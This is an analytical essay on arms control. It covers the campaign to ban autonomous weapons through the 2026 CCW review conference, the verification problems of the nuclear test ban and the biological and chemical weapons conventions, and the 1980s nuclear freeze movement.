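In 2020, when only 30 states supported a ban on autonomous weapons, the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign for a ban with those against blinding lasers and landmines. Sauer belonged to a group of scholars that had helped to start the autonomous weapons campaign, so their criticism was sympathetic. They examined how each campaign presented its issue, how it tried to persuade governments and the public, and which institution it chose.

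They found little wrong with the campaign's organising. Like its predecessors, it had built a broad coalition, supplied diplomats with expertise and won the support of influential organisations. They thought its mistake was copying arguments and a treaty design that suited other weapons. Campaigners had said machines could not distinguish civilians from soldiers, an argument that had worked well against landmines because a mine will never be able to do so. But autonomous weapons may improve, and a government can always reply that the next model will comply with the law.

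Rosert and Sauer therefore recommended arguing that letting machines make life-and-death decisions violates human dignity, an ethical objection that better technology could not refute. They also advised campaigners to demand that states keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, rather than demanding a ban on a category of weapon. This duty would not require a list of forbidden machines and would also cover weapons not yet invented. Finally, they proposed staying in the CCW but challenging its tradition of consensus, because the convention does not strictly require consensus and members could in theory decide by majority vote.

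The advice to require meaningful human control addresses the problem of defining an autonomous weapon but creates two others. Horowitz and Macdonald had already observed that it moves the dispute to the definition of "meaningful". A fighter pilot typically doesn't visually confirm a ground target before bombing it, and other people have done much of the work of finding and choosing it. If that counts as meaningful control, the rule may change very little, and if it doesn't, the rule would outlaw ordinary air warfare. The second problem is that the requirement would apply to every weapon an army owns, which makes it much broader than a ban on one class of weapon.

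The argument from dignity is harder to assess. Mines and booby traps also kill without anyone choosing the victim, and critics seldom objected to them for that reason. Letting a program choose the victim may be worse than leaving a trap, but campaigners would have to explain why.

Both earlier campaigns in Rosert and Sauer's comparison succeeded, so it can show what successful campaigns had but not whether failed ones lacked it. Rosert and Sauer partly acknowledge this limit when they write that they cannot rank the factors. The laser campaign also got its ban without much public mobilisation, in the same consensus forum where the campaign against autonomous weapons has struggled.

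Events since then are a rough test of that advice. The campaign had begun to move towards a duty of human control in 2019. By 2026 the ICRC and many governments were calling for a treaty that would preserve meaningful human control through a mix of prohibitions and regulations. Many more states came to support binding rules, but the United States and Russia did not. No one has yet tried the majority vote.

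### From the 2013 launch to the votes in New York

Opposition to autonomous weapons started in universities. In 2009 a roboticist, a physicist and two philosophers founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sauer later joined. Human Rights Watch took up the subject in a 2012 report, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in 2013. Several of the campaign's leaders, including Jody Williams and Mary Wareham, had worked on the landmine ban.

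Governments responded quickly at first. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, presented a report on autonomous weapons to the Human Rights Council, and a French initiative then brought the subject to the CCW. Its members held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. By 2020 the campaign had about 160 member organisations in 66 countries. But the expert group could only discuss and report. The eleven principles that the CCW adopted in 2019 include one that people are responsible for decisions to use weapons, but they created no new obligations.

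In 2023 the CCW gave the group a stronger task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", though it had to do so by consensus and "without prejudging its nature". The Dutch chair then wrote a draft and revised it from session to session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the campaign's own monitoring team, records growing support for the draft. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had risen to more than 70.

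Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions are not binding. In December 2023 the Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to ask the secretary-general to collect governments' views. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York. Russia voted against both resolutions, while the United States did not oppose either.

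By 2026 the United States had joined the opponents. On 29 October the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel cast the other four votes against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

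These majorities make support for a treaty look firmer than it is, because an "instrument" can be voluntary. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats named the governments that resisted binding rules in Geneva the following month. They listed the United States, Israel and four countries that had not voted against the October resolution: Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

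### The conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama sponsored the main proposal for the review conference. They wanted negotiations on a new CCW protocol, with 25 days of meetings in 2027 and a draft ready for that year's annual meeting. Their text left the negotiators to decide which weapons to prohibit or restrict, building on the elements that the expert group had agreed in September. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule, with 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028.

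The sponsors and most other governments argued that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Russia said these laws already cover autonomous weapons. According to Jurist, Russia also cited an earlier paper in which it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States favoured voluntary norms and, NPR reports, proposed spending five years discussing optional guidelines.

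A dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day of talks, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia kept out observers, including the European Union, and the other delegations continued the talks informally to get around its veto.

Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, gives the most detailed account of how the proposal was then weakened. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement in a draft treaty. The text now listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday delegates considered a "framework protocol", which few of them seemed to understand. The proposal then became a plain protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and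 then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements and no such presumption.

At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept any negotiations. By half past three, both phrases were gone. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the sponsors gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

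The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" the instrument, and members will decide only afterwards whether it should bind them. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the decision a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. In The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, one diplomat said that a protocol "remains a possibility". The CCW has not adopted the campaign's demand, and the decision does not require any government to change its behaviour.

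### Scope, military value and the consensus rule

The comparison with lasers suggests that the campaign against autonomous weapons may have failed because its scope was too broad. Protocol IV bans a weapon that engineers can recognise from its specification and does not restrict the rest of laser technology. Nobody has found an equally clear way to separate the autonomous weapons that should be banned from the rest, and a government might reasonably refuse to give up something it cannot identify.

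The proposal before the conference in November asked governments to start negotiating, with the content still open, rather than to accept a broad ban. The United States and Russia could have joined those talks, demanded a text as narrow as Protocol IV and blocked anything wider. The United States secured its preferred wording in much this way in 1995. In 2026 it sought voluntary guidelines, and Russia refused to negotiate at all. Both may have feared that talks would put pressure on them to accept more than they wanted. Still, a dispute over scope alone does not explain why they would not discuss a narrow rule.

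Military value explains this better. Autonomous weapons can keep fighting when jamming cuts the link to their operators, react faster than any person, and operate with fewer people. They could also hunt submarines at depths where radio does not reach. Horowitz and Macdonald thought in 2017 that uncertainty about these advantages would itself discourage a ban, since no state wants to renounce a weapon that may prove important. Evidence that governments value the weapons has grown since then. In October 2026, a month before the conference, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Several of the governments that resisted binding rules are also major arms producers.

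China's position complicates this explanation. China develops military AI on a large scale, but in 2018 it expressed support for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. Its definition covered only weapons that met several conditions, including that nobody could switch them off once launched. A ban on these terms would be narrow and easy for armies to accept, but it would exclude nearly every autonomous weapon now in development. The laser protocol was also easy for armies to accept, but it did cover a weapon that China was selling. The autonomous weapons ban that military powers would most readily sign may therefore achieve almost nothing.

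The consensus rule let individual states block the proposal, but it cannot be the whole cause of the failure, because Protocol IV passed under the same rule when no state chose to block it. Removing Russia's veto alone would probably not have produced a mandate for binding rules, since the United States and several other governments also resisted them. A majority vote would have made more difference, because the campaign counted 98 states, well over half of the CCW's members, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

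A treaty adopted by majority, whether in the CCW or in a separate process like the one that banned landmines, would not solve the problem of restraint, because the countries most likely to stay out are among the leading developers of autonomous weapons. The consensus rule is a good explanation for the lack of a treaty, but the weapons' military value is a better guide to how much restraint a treaty would bring.

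Political conditions also differed between the two conferences. In 1995 the Cold War was over, and American and Russian diplomats could settle technical questions fairly easily. In 2026 Russia was fighting in Ukraine, where both armies depended heavily on drones. Some of Russia's obstruction, such as the dispute over observers, may have had little to do with autonomous weapons. With only two cases to compare, it is not possible to separate the effect of these conditions from the effects of the other differences.

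The next two years offer a better test of why the campaign has not won a ban. It especially wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. A binding ban on only those weapons would leave missile defences and anti-radar drones legal. If the United States and Russia accept that narrower ban, the breadth of the original demand was probably the main obstacle. If they reject it, the more likely obstacle was the weapons' military value, which better drafting would not have overcome.

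## Verification: nuclear tests, biological weapons and chemical weapons

A government willing to give up a weapon still wants to know whether its rivals have done the same, and to find out early enough to respond if they have not. The campaign against nuclear testing is a good case for studying how this need conflicts with military secrecy, because scientists worked out in advance which explosions they could detect from abroad.

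### The trade-off between detection and secrecy

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this conflict mathematically. One state might secretly arm while another watches it. They can make a deal in which the first state stays unarmed and gets better terms in their other disputes. If the watching state catches the first state cheating, the deal ends and they may return to an arms race or a war.

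The first state will keep the deal only if cheating would cost it at least as much as it could gain. Leaving out a factor that discounts later payoffs, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding the costs of arming and conflict, and the most the other side can offer as a reward. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than after being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side of the formula is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

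An arms agreement needs better detection when a state could build the weapon faster or when the weapon is more decisive. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a technically advanced state, which would need less monitoring under a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons than under a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads would change the balance of power less if it already had a hundred.

The formula sets a minimum level of detection. Detection also has a maximum, because a state that learns too much about the other would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the deal. If spies and satellites can reach the minimum, states can agree without inspections. Otherwise, they need inspections that reach the minimum without exceeding the maximum, and if no such inspections exist, they cannot make a deal.

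Coe and Vaynman find examples of each outcome. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s could work without inspectors because the British Admiralty expected to learn of any new battleship before long. The same powers could not agree on limits for armies and air forces. Britain opposed the necessary inspections partly because it did not want other governments to know that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 covered mobile missiles that satellites could miss. Its negotiators found a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

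In Iraq in the 1990s, the office that concealed weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam kept obstructing inspectors even after he had no banned weapons left to hide.

Much of this evidence comes from documents that officials wrote before they knew the outcome, so it is less prone to hindsight bias than the evidence for most explanations of arms control. But the model assumes that states punish the cheating they detect and that monitors never mistake innocent activity for cheating. Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent false alarms would make deals harder, and false alarms were the main problem with nuclear tests.

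Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later studied why the trade-off is worse for some technologies. They argue that inspectors have to examine a technology more closely when its military and civilian versions look alike, and that they see more unrelated secrets when armies and businesses use it widely.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft and tanks: agreements use outside observation or limited inspections |
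| Military and civilian versions look alike | Nuclear material: agreements need close inspections, which states can accept | Cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies, some of which changed groups as they developed. The easiest group has only two cases, so the evidence for it is thin. The only agreement they found in the hardest group was the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because of its verification problems. They expect military AI to belong to this group too.

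### The campaign against fallout

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). In 1954 an American bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima spread fallout over a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and the radiation contributed to the death of a crew member.

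SANE's first newspaper advertisement, in November 1957, had 48 signatories and called for an immediate end to atomic explosions, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Professors Request End of Arms Race* (1957). An advertisement the following spring asked only for that summer's Pacific tests to be postponed. It urged Americans to write to the president and Congress, and warned of harm to thousands of babies. TIME's *How Sane the SANE?* described it with some scepticism. SANE grew to about 25,000 members, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling released a petition against testing that thousands of scientists had signed.

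Other scientists concentrated on supplying facts. The American Physical Society's *From Alamogordo to the Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* describes a citizens' committee formed in St Louis in March 1958, whose leaders included the physicist Edward Condon and the biologist Barry Commoner. Later that year the committee began asking families for baby teeth so that it could measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that the body treats like calcium. Strontium-90 fell on grass, passed through cows into milk, and settled in children's bones and teeth. Families eventually sent in about 300,000 teeth. The first results, published in 1961, showed that strontium-90 levels had risen in children born during the early 1950s.

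The survey measured exposure and could not show that fallout had made any child ill. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health. Decades later, in 2001, a US government study tentatively estimated that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 American deaths from cancer. Parents objected to radioactive material in their children's teeth without needing an estimate of deaths.

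Some evidence suggests that these worries reached the White House. In 1954, President Eisenhower told his advisers that a moratorium might improve the country's image, complaining that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". At a meeting in April 1962, everyone except President Kennedy seemed to think that radiation in milk was "no real problem", according to a memorandum cited in the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Meyer's study of anti-nuclear movements, *How to Save the World*, notes that the test ban treaty followed a large international movement. That sequence alone is weak evidence that the movement led to the treaty, but the Eisenhower and Kennedy records suggest that public concern made presidents more interested in a ban.

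### Why small underground tests escaped detection

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to decide how to detect violations. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for American intelligence officers, explains their conclusions.

A nuclear explosion in the air sends out a pressure wave and a radio signal. It also releases radioactive debris, which the wind carries across borders and aircraft can collect over international waters. Instruments can pick up the sound of even a small underwater explosion 10,000 kilometres away. Lightning and meteors can produce some of the same signals, but debris usually confirms whether an explosion was nuclear.

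A deep underground explosion traps its debris, so distant instruments record only a tremor. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the ground first moves towards some stations and away from others. To tell an explosion from an earthquake, the experts wanted clear records of this first movement from at least five stations. Background noise can hide the first movement if the explosion is small.

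The Western scientists calculated that identifying one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 stations, while the Soviet side proposed 100. They compromised by designing a system for explosions of at least five kilotons (about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb), with up to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships. The system would identify about 90 per cent of underground events of that size. The rest might produce up to a hundred inspection requests a year. Inspectors would have to look for fresh tunnels or signs of recent work, and perhaps drill hundreds of feet for radioactive material.

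The three powers began negotiating in October 1958, after a rush of final tests. Their moratorium had no inspections and lasted nearly three years, as CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts. It ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin.

### The dispute over inspections

The negotiators argued for years about how many unexplained tremors foreign inspectors could investigate on site each year. Alexander Akalovsky, an American official involved in the talks, recalled in ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)* (2016) that a suspicious "wiggle on the seismograph" was supposed to trigger a visit. The two sides' proposed numbers moved closer, but they never agreed on one.

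| Date | American figure | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4 (30 over seven years) | 2 or 3, possibly to be withdrawn |
| July 1963 | Demand dropped along with the ban on underground tests | None |

TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* lists most of these offers. A newspaper report from the time, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, describes the April 1963 offer.

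A misunderstanding over the number of inspections made matters worse. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered to accept two to four, and he wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 to agree. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only numbers Dean had mentioned were eight to ten. Dean had held the relevant conversations without an interpreter.

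The gap between three inspections a year and seven mattered less for catching cheats than the dispute over it suggests. The United States originally proposed 20, which would have covered a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, implying about a hundred tremors a year. If inspectors had chosen among them at random, a hidden test would have had a 7 per cent chance of a visit under a quota of seven and 3 per cent under a quota of three. In practice they would have chosen the most suspicious tremors, so the chances would have been higher under either quota, though a visit might still have found nothing.

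Secrecy was probably more important to the Soviet side. Khrushchev said more than three inspections would amount to spying. He later wrote that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", a fear much like Britain's about its stocks in the 1930s. He had some reason for suspicion, since Eisenhower had seen inspections as a way to open up Soviet society. Kennedy offered precautions against spying while inspectors travelled to a site, but these would not have hidden everything Khrushchev wanted to hide.

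The Senate, as well as the science, shaped the American position. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, was willing to accept an imperfect system that still discouraged cheating, but conservative Republican senators insisted on an ironclad one. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued at the time that better seismology had made the American demand for on-site inspections look unwarranted.

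### What the 1963 treaty banned

When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev said he would not accept any inspections. The negotiators set underground tests aside, and on 25 July they initialled the Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, where each side could detect them with its own instruments. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, accepted it on conditions that included better equipment for monitoring compliance.

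The treaty gave SANE part of what it had demanded in 1957. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain have not tested in the atmosphere since, though France and China refused to sign and continued doing so for years. The superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more of them than before.

Verifiability explains which tests the treaty banned better than it explains when the negotiators reached agreement. The United States had proposed a ban covering the same three environments in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963. By then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, Khrushchev had fallen out with China, and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy had pleased him. The narrower ban also restricted the armed forces much less than a complete one would have, because their laboratories could go on developing weapons through underground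 tests. And it met the public's main concern by ending the tests that caused most of the fallout.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced biological weapons because of their limited military use, so it expected to lose little if another member cheated.

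The Soviet Union saw more value in biological weapons. Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to help conceal a much larger weapons programme. At its peak the whole programme may have employed 60,000 people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980 but had no right to inspect the plant. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

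Inspections might not have exposed the programme either, because a factory can use the same equipment to grow bacteria for vaccines and for weapons. UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than any treaty is likely to grant, but Iraq hid most of its biological programme from them for years. Coe and Vaynman attribute its discovery to the chance defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law.

In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial secrets and biological defence work at risk. Vaynman and Volpe would predict this difficulty for a widely used technology whose military and civilian forms look alike.

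### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, has much stronger checks. Members declare their weapons and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit the sites and watch the weapons being destroyed. A member can also request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory.

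Many industries use the same chemicals as weapons makers, which makes cheating hard to rule out. But armies keep chemical weapons in a few specialised units, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. Chemical companies worried more about their trade secrets and pressed for limits on inspections to protect them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. Eight of them together declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the OPCW confirmed in July 2023 that the last of these had been destroyed. Russia and the United States, which held most of the total, both missed the final deadline of 2012.

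Undeclared weapons have been a bigger problem. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later found that its forces had used sarin in 2017 and dropped chlorine on Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Also in 2018, someone used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which had finished destroying its declared stocks the year before. Russia denied responsibility. In the convention's first 25 years, no member used its right to request a short-notice inspection.

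Inspectors have been good at confirming the destruction of declared weapons but less reliable at finding hidden ones. Even so, the known violations of the chemical convention are far smaller than the Soviet biological programme. Inspections probably don't explain all of this difference, because the Soviet Union signed the biological convention during an arms race, whereas the chemical convention came after the Cold War, when Russia and the United States were ready to dispose of ageing stocks.

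### When a ban needs inspections

Some bans have held without inspections. Governments agreed in 1899 not to use bullets that expand in the body, and armies have generally complied, although the United States never joined and has issued expanding pistol ammunition to some of its troops. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspections either.

In both cases a state would gain little by cheating, and its enemy would soon find out. Surgeons can recognise wounds from expanding bullets, and an army that is shot at with them can issue its own. Fear of such retaliation often keeps armies within the rules. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. The threat of retaliation does not protect people who cannot retaliate, such as the residents of Douma.

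The need for inspections can grow when a ban becomes broader, as it did with poison gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas but let states keep it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy broke the rule, and a stock of gas made this threat to retaliate credible. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention banned the stocks too, so members could no longer retaliate in kind and had more reason to want early warning of cheating.

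States need inspections when one of them could gain a lot by cheating and the others could not detect it from outside in time to respond. A hidden stock of nuclear weapons might give a country a decisive advantage before its rivals could react, especially if they had given up theirs, but a hidden stock of landmines or blinding lasers rarely would.

Early detection is also of little use if nobody responds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports this argument, since it continued for about a decade after the United States raised suspicions about Sverdlovsk. The response to Syria was stronger but inconsistent. The United States, Britain and France bombed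 Syrian facilities within days of the Douma attack, but members of the Chemical Weapons Convention didn't suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

By this standard, the United States may have asked for more inspections than a complete test ban needed. One small secret explosion would have added little to the Soviet arsenal, and turning its results into usable weapons would have taken years. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought the country would be at greater risk without a treaty than with one. The Joint Chiefs and the physicist Edward Teller disagreed, because they thought the United States needed testing to maintain its superiority and feared that the Soviet Union would continue testing in secret. How much verification a treaty needed depended partly on whose estimate of the danger prevailed, and Kennedy needed the votes of senators who were harder to reassure than McNamara.

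## Public support: the nuclear freeze

Public alarm about fallout helped bring about the 1963 test ban, but the treaty left both superpowers free to build more weapons. In 1980 American peace groups began the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign to stop the buildup. It asked for much more than SANE had in 1957 and attracted far more supporters, so it is a good test of whether mass support can win a broad demand that the government opposes.

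### Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher who ran a small institute in Massachusetts, thought the peace movement of the late 1970s was weak because its groups wanted different things, from stopping a single missile to complete disarmament. Meanwhile, the Senate seemed unlikely to approve SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union that capped long-range nuclear weapons, and Forsberg considered even that treaty feeble.

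In December 1979 Forsberg urged a conference of about 600 activists to unite behind one medium-sized demand. In a 1987 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, she recalled thinking that neither small nor utopian demands motivated people, and that proposals binding only the United States put them off. Several peace groups were already calling for an American moratorium, and her main change was to apply it to the Soviet Union as well.

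Her four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* appeared in April 1980. It asked the two governments for "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons" and of the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Neither side would have to give up anything it already had, though the campaign hoped reductions would follow.

The rule behind this simple sentence was complicated. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* describes a fuller version that Forsberg published in 1982, which would also have stopped the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons. Each side could repair its old missiles or replace them with the same type, and could build new submarines if they carried existing missiles. Supporters had three different suggestions for handling the many fighter aircraft that can drop either nuclear or conventional bombs, including leaving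 them out of the freeze. The campaign never settled on an authoritative text. This probably made it easier to recruit supporters, but two experts would often have disagreed about which existing equipment was allowed.

### The scale of support

The nuclear freeze first went to a vote in November 1980, when it won in 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, traces the campaign's growth from there. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. On 12 June, nearly a million people joined a demonstration in New York, the largest political rally in the United States up to that time. The campaign's petitions gathered 2.3 million signatures.

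That autumn ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties held referendums on the freeze. The freeze lost in Arizona and three of the localities, and won everywhere else. The campaign counted 11.6 million votes in favour and 7.9 million against, according to *The SDI* (Santese, 2023).

Five polls in 1983 found average support for the freeze of 72 per cent, with 20 per cent opposed. By that November, more than 370 city councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures had endorsed it. The main trade union federation and most large religious bodies had also endorsed it. The Catholic bishops' 1983 letter on nuclear weapons called for an agreement in almost the same words as the freeze proposal, though it did not name the freeze.

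Support was softer than the polls suggested. Pollsters usually asked about a "verifiable" freeze, but much of the dispute was about whether a freeze could be verified. In the referendums, where opponents could make their case, about 60 per cent voted yes. The most closely fought contest was in California, where supporters spent about $2 million on advertising, opponents ran television advertisements with the actor Charlton Heston, and the freeze won by 52 per cent to 48.

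Many people voted for both the freeze and politicians who opposed it. On the day California approved the freeze, it elected Pete Wilson, an opponent of the measure, to the US Senate. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* reports that in 1980 the freeze won in 30 of the 33 Massachusetts communities that chose Ronald Reagan for president. Officials who opposed the freeze could therefore hope to keep its supporters' votes.

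### Congress and the 1984 election

The campaign had planned to spend several years building local strength before turning to Congress, but politicians moved sooner. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a non-binding resolution, with an identical one in the House. It called on the two governments to "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze, whereas Forsberg had asked for an immediate one.

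The House rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982 by 204 votes to 202. Freeze supporters claimed a net gain of 20 to 30 seats in the November elections, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a resolution by 278 votes to 149, but opponents had added many amendments. One would have ended the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set period, and another protected work on modernising American weapons. Both sides claimed victory. The Republican-controlled Senate set the freeze aside on 31 October by 58 votes to 40.

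Soon after the House vote, Congress approved money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that a freeze would have forbidden. Members could vote for both because the freeze resolution was not binding. In December 1983 the campaign decided to ask Congress for a binding measure. This would end funding for testing nuclear warheads, and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, as long as the Soviet Union stopped the same activities. According to the National Academies, the campaign lost some of its supporters in Congress as a result, because they could no longer both back the freeze and vote for the MX.

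The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and their candidate, Walter Mondale, had long supported it. Reagan won 59 per cent of the vote and 49 states, and he never negotiated a freeze.

The Soviet Union, the other government Forsberg had addressed, accepted the idea, at least in public. It proposed a freeze at the United Nations in October 1983, and the General Assembly endorsed it that December by 84 votes to 19. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda. The proposal also came a month after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, when few American politicians wanted to be seen agreeing with Moscow.

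### The administration's objections

Reagan's main objection was that the Soviet Union was ahead and a freeze would make its lead permanent. In March 1982 he said that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority". It had recently deployed several new land-based missiles, and the administration feared that they could destroy most of America's land-based missiles in a first strike. A freeze would have cancelled the MX, the Trident II submarine missile, two new bombers, and the cruise and Pershing II missiles that the United States planned to put in Western Europe. The Soviet Union already had about 600 intermediate-range missiles that could hit America's allies, and the United States had no comparable missiles.

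Freeze supporters answered that the two arsenals were roughly equal. The Soviet Union had more missiles, but the United States had more warheads, more long-range bombers and better cruise missiles. Critics of the freeze conceded that the United States had more warheads. Supporters also argued that each country could destroy the other many times over, so a lead in one type of missile mattered little. This was a good answer if the weapons served only to deter an attack, but the administration believed that an advantage in numbers could also help the Soviet Union in a crisis.

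Some critics who thought the arsenals were equal made a more technical objection. The freeze would have stopped new bombers and missiles but not new air defences or submarine detectors, so existing American bombers might have become easier to shoot down and submarines easier to find. The House tried to fix this by including some of those defences in the freeze proposed in its 1983 resolution, which made the freeze even broader and harder to verify.

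Verification was the other main objection. Satellites could show missile silos and seismometers could detect most tests, but neither could reveal warhead assembly inside a building. The administration said even very intrusive inspections would give little confidence that production had stopped. Small missiles and aircraft with both nuclear and conventional roles were also hard to monitor. Some experts who had defended the verification of earlier treaties shared these doubts. They expected the necessary inspections to be too intrusive for either side to accept, and to take years just to negotiate.

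Supporters replied that a complete halt would be easier to check than a partial one. If some production is legal, inspectors have to work out whether each new missile is within the limit, but under a freeze any new missile is a violation. The plants that make plutonium and enriched uranium are large, and American intelligence already watched the Soviet ones.

Supporters also argued that a little cheating would not matter when each side had 20,000 to 30,000 warheads. Coe and Vaynman's model supports this argument, which is a strong reply to the fear of a few hidden warheads. This argument is a weaker reply to concerns about the time needed to write the rules, because even a ban on everything had to define "repair", "replacement" and "nuclear-capable aircraft".

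### The White House counter-campaign

The administration took little notice of the American movement until early 1982, when Kennedy and Hatfield's resolution brought it into the national news. Robert McFarlane, then the deputy national security adviser, chaired a group with members from the CIA, the State and Defense departments and other agencies. According to Wittner's essay in Boston Review, McFarlane recalled telling the group that its members and all their deputies had to make at least four public appearances within thirty days. The effort lasted about a year.

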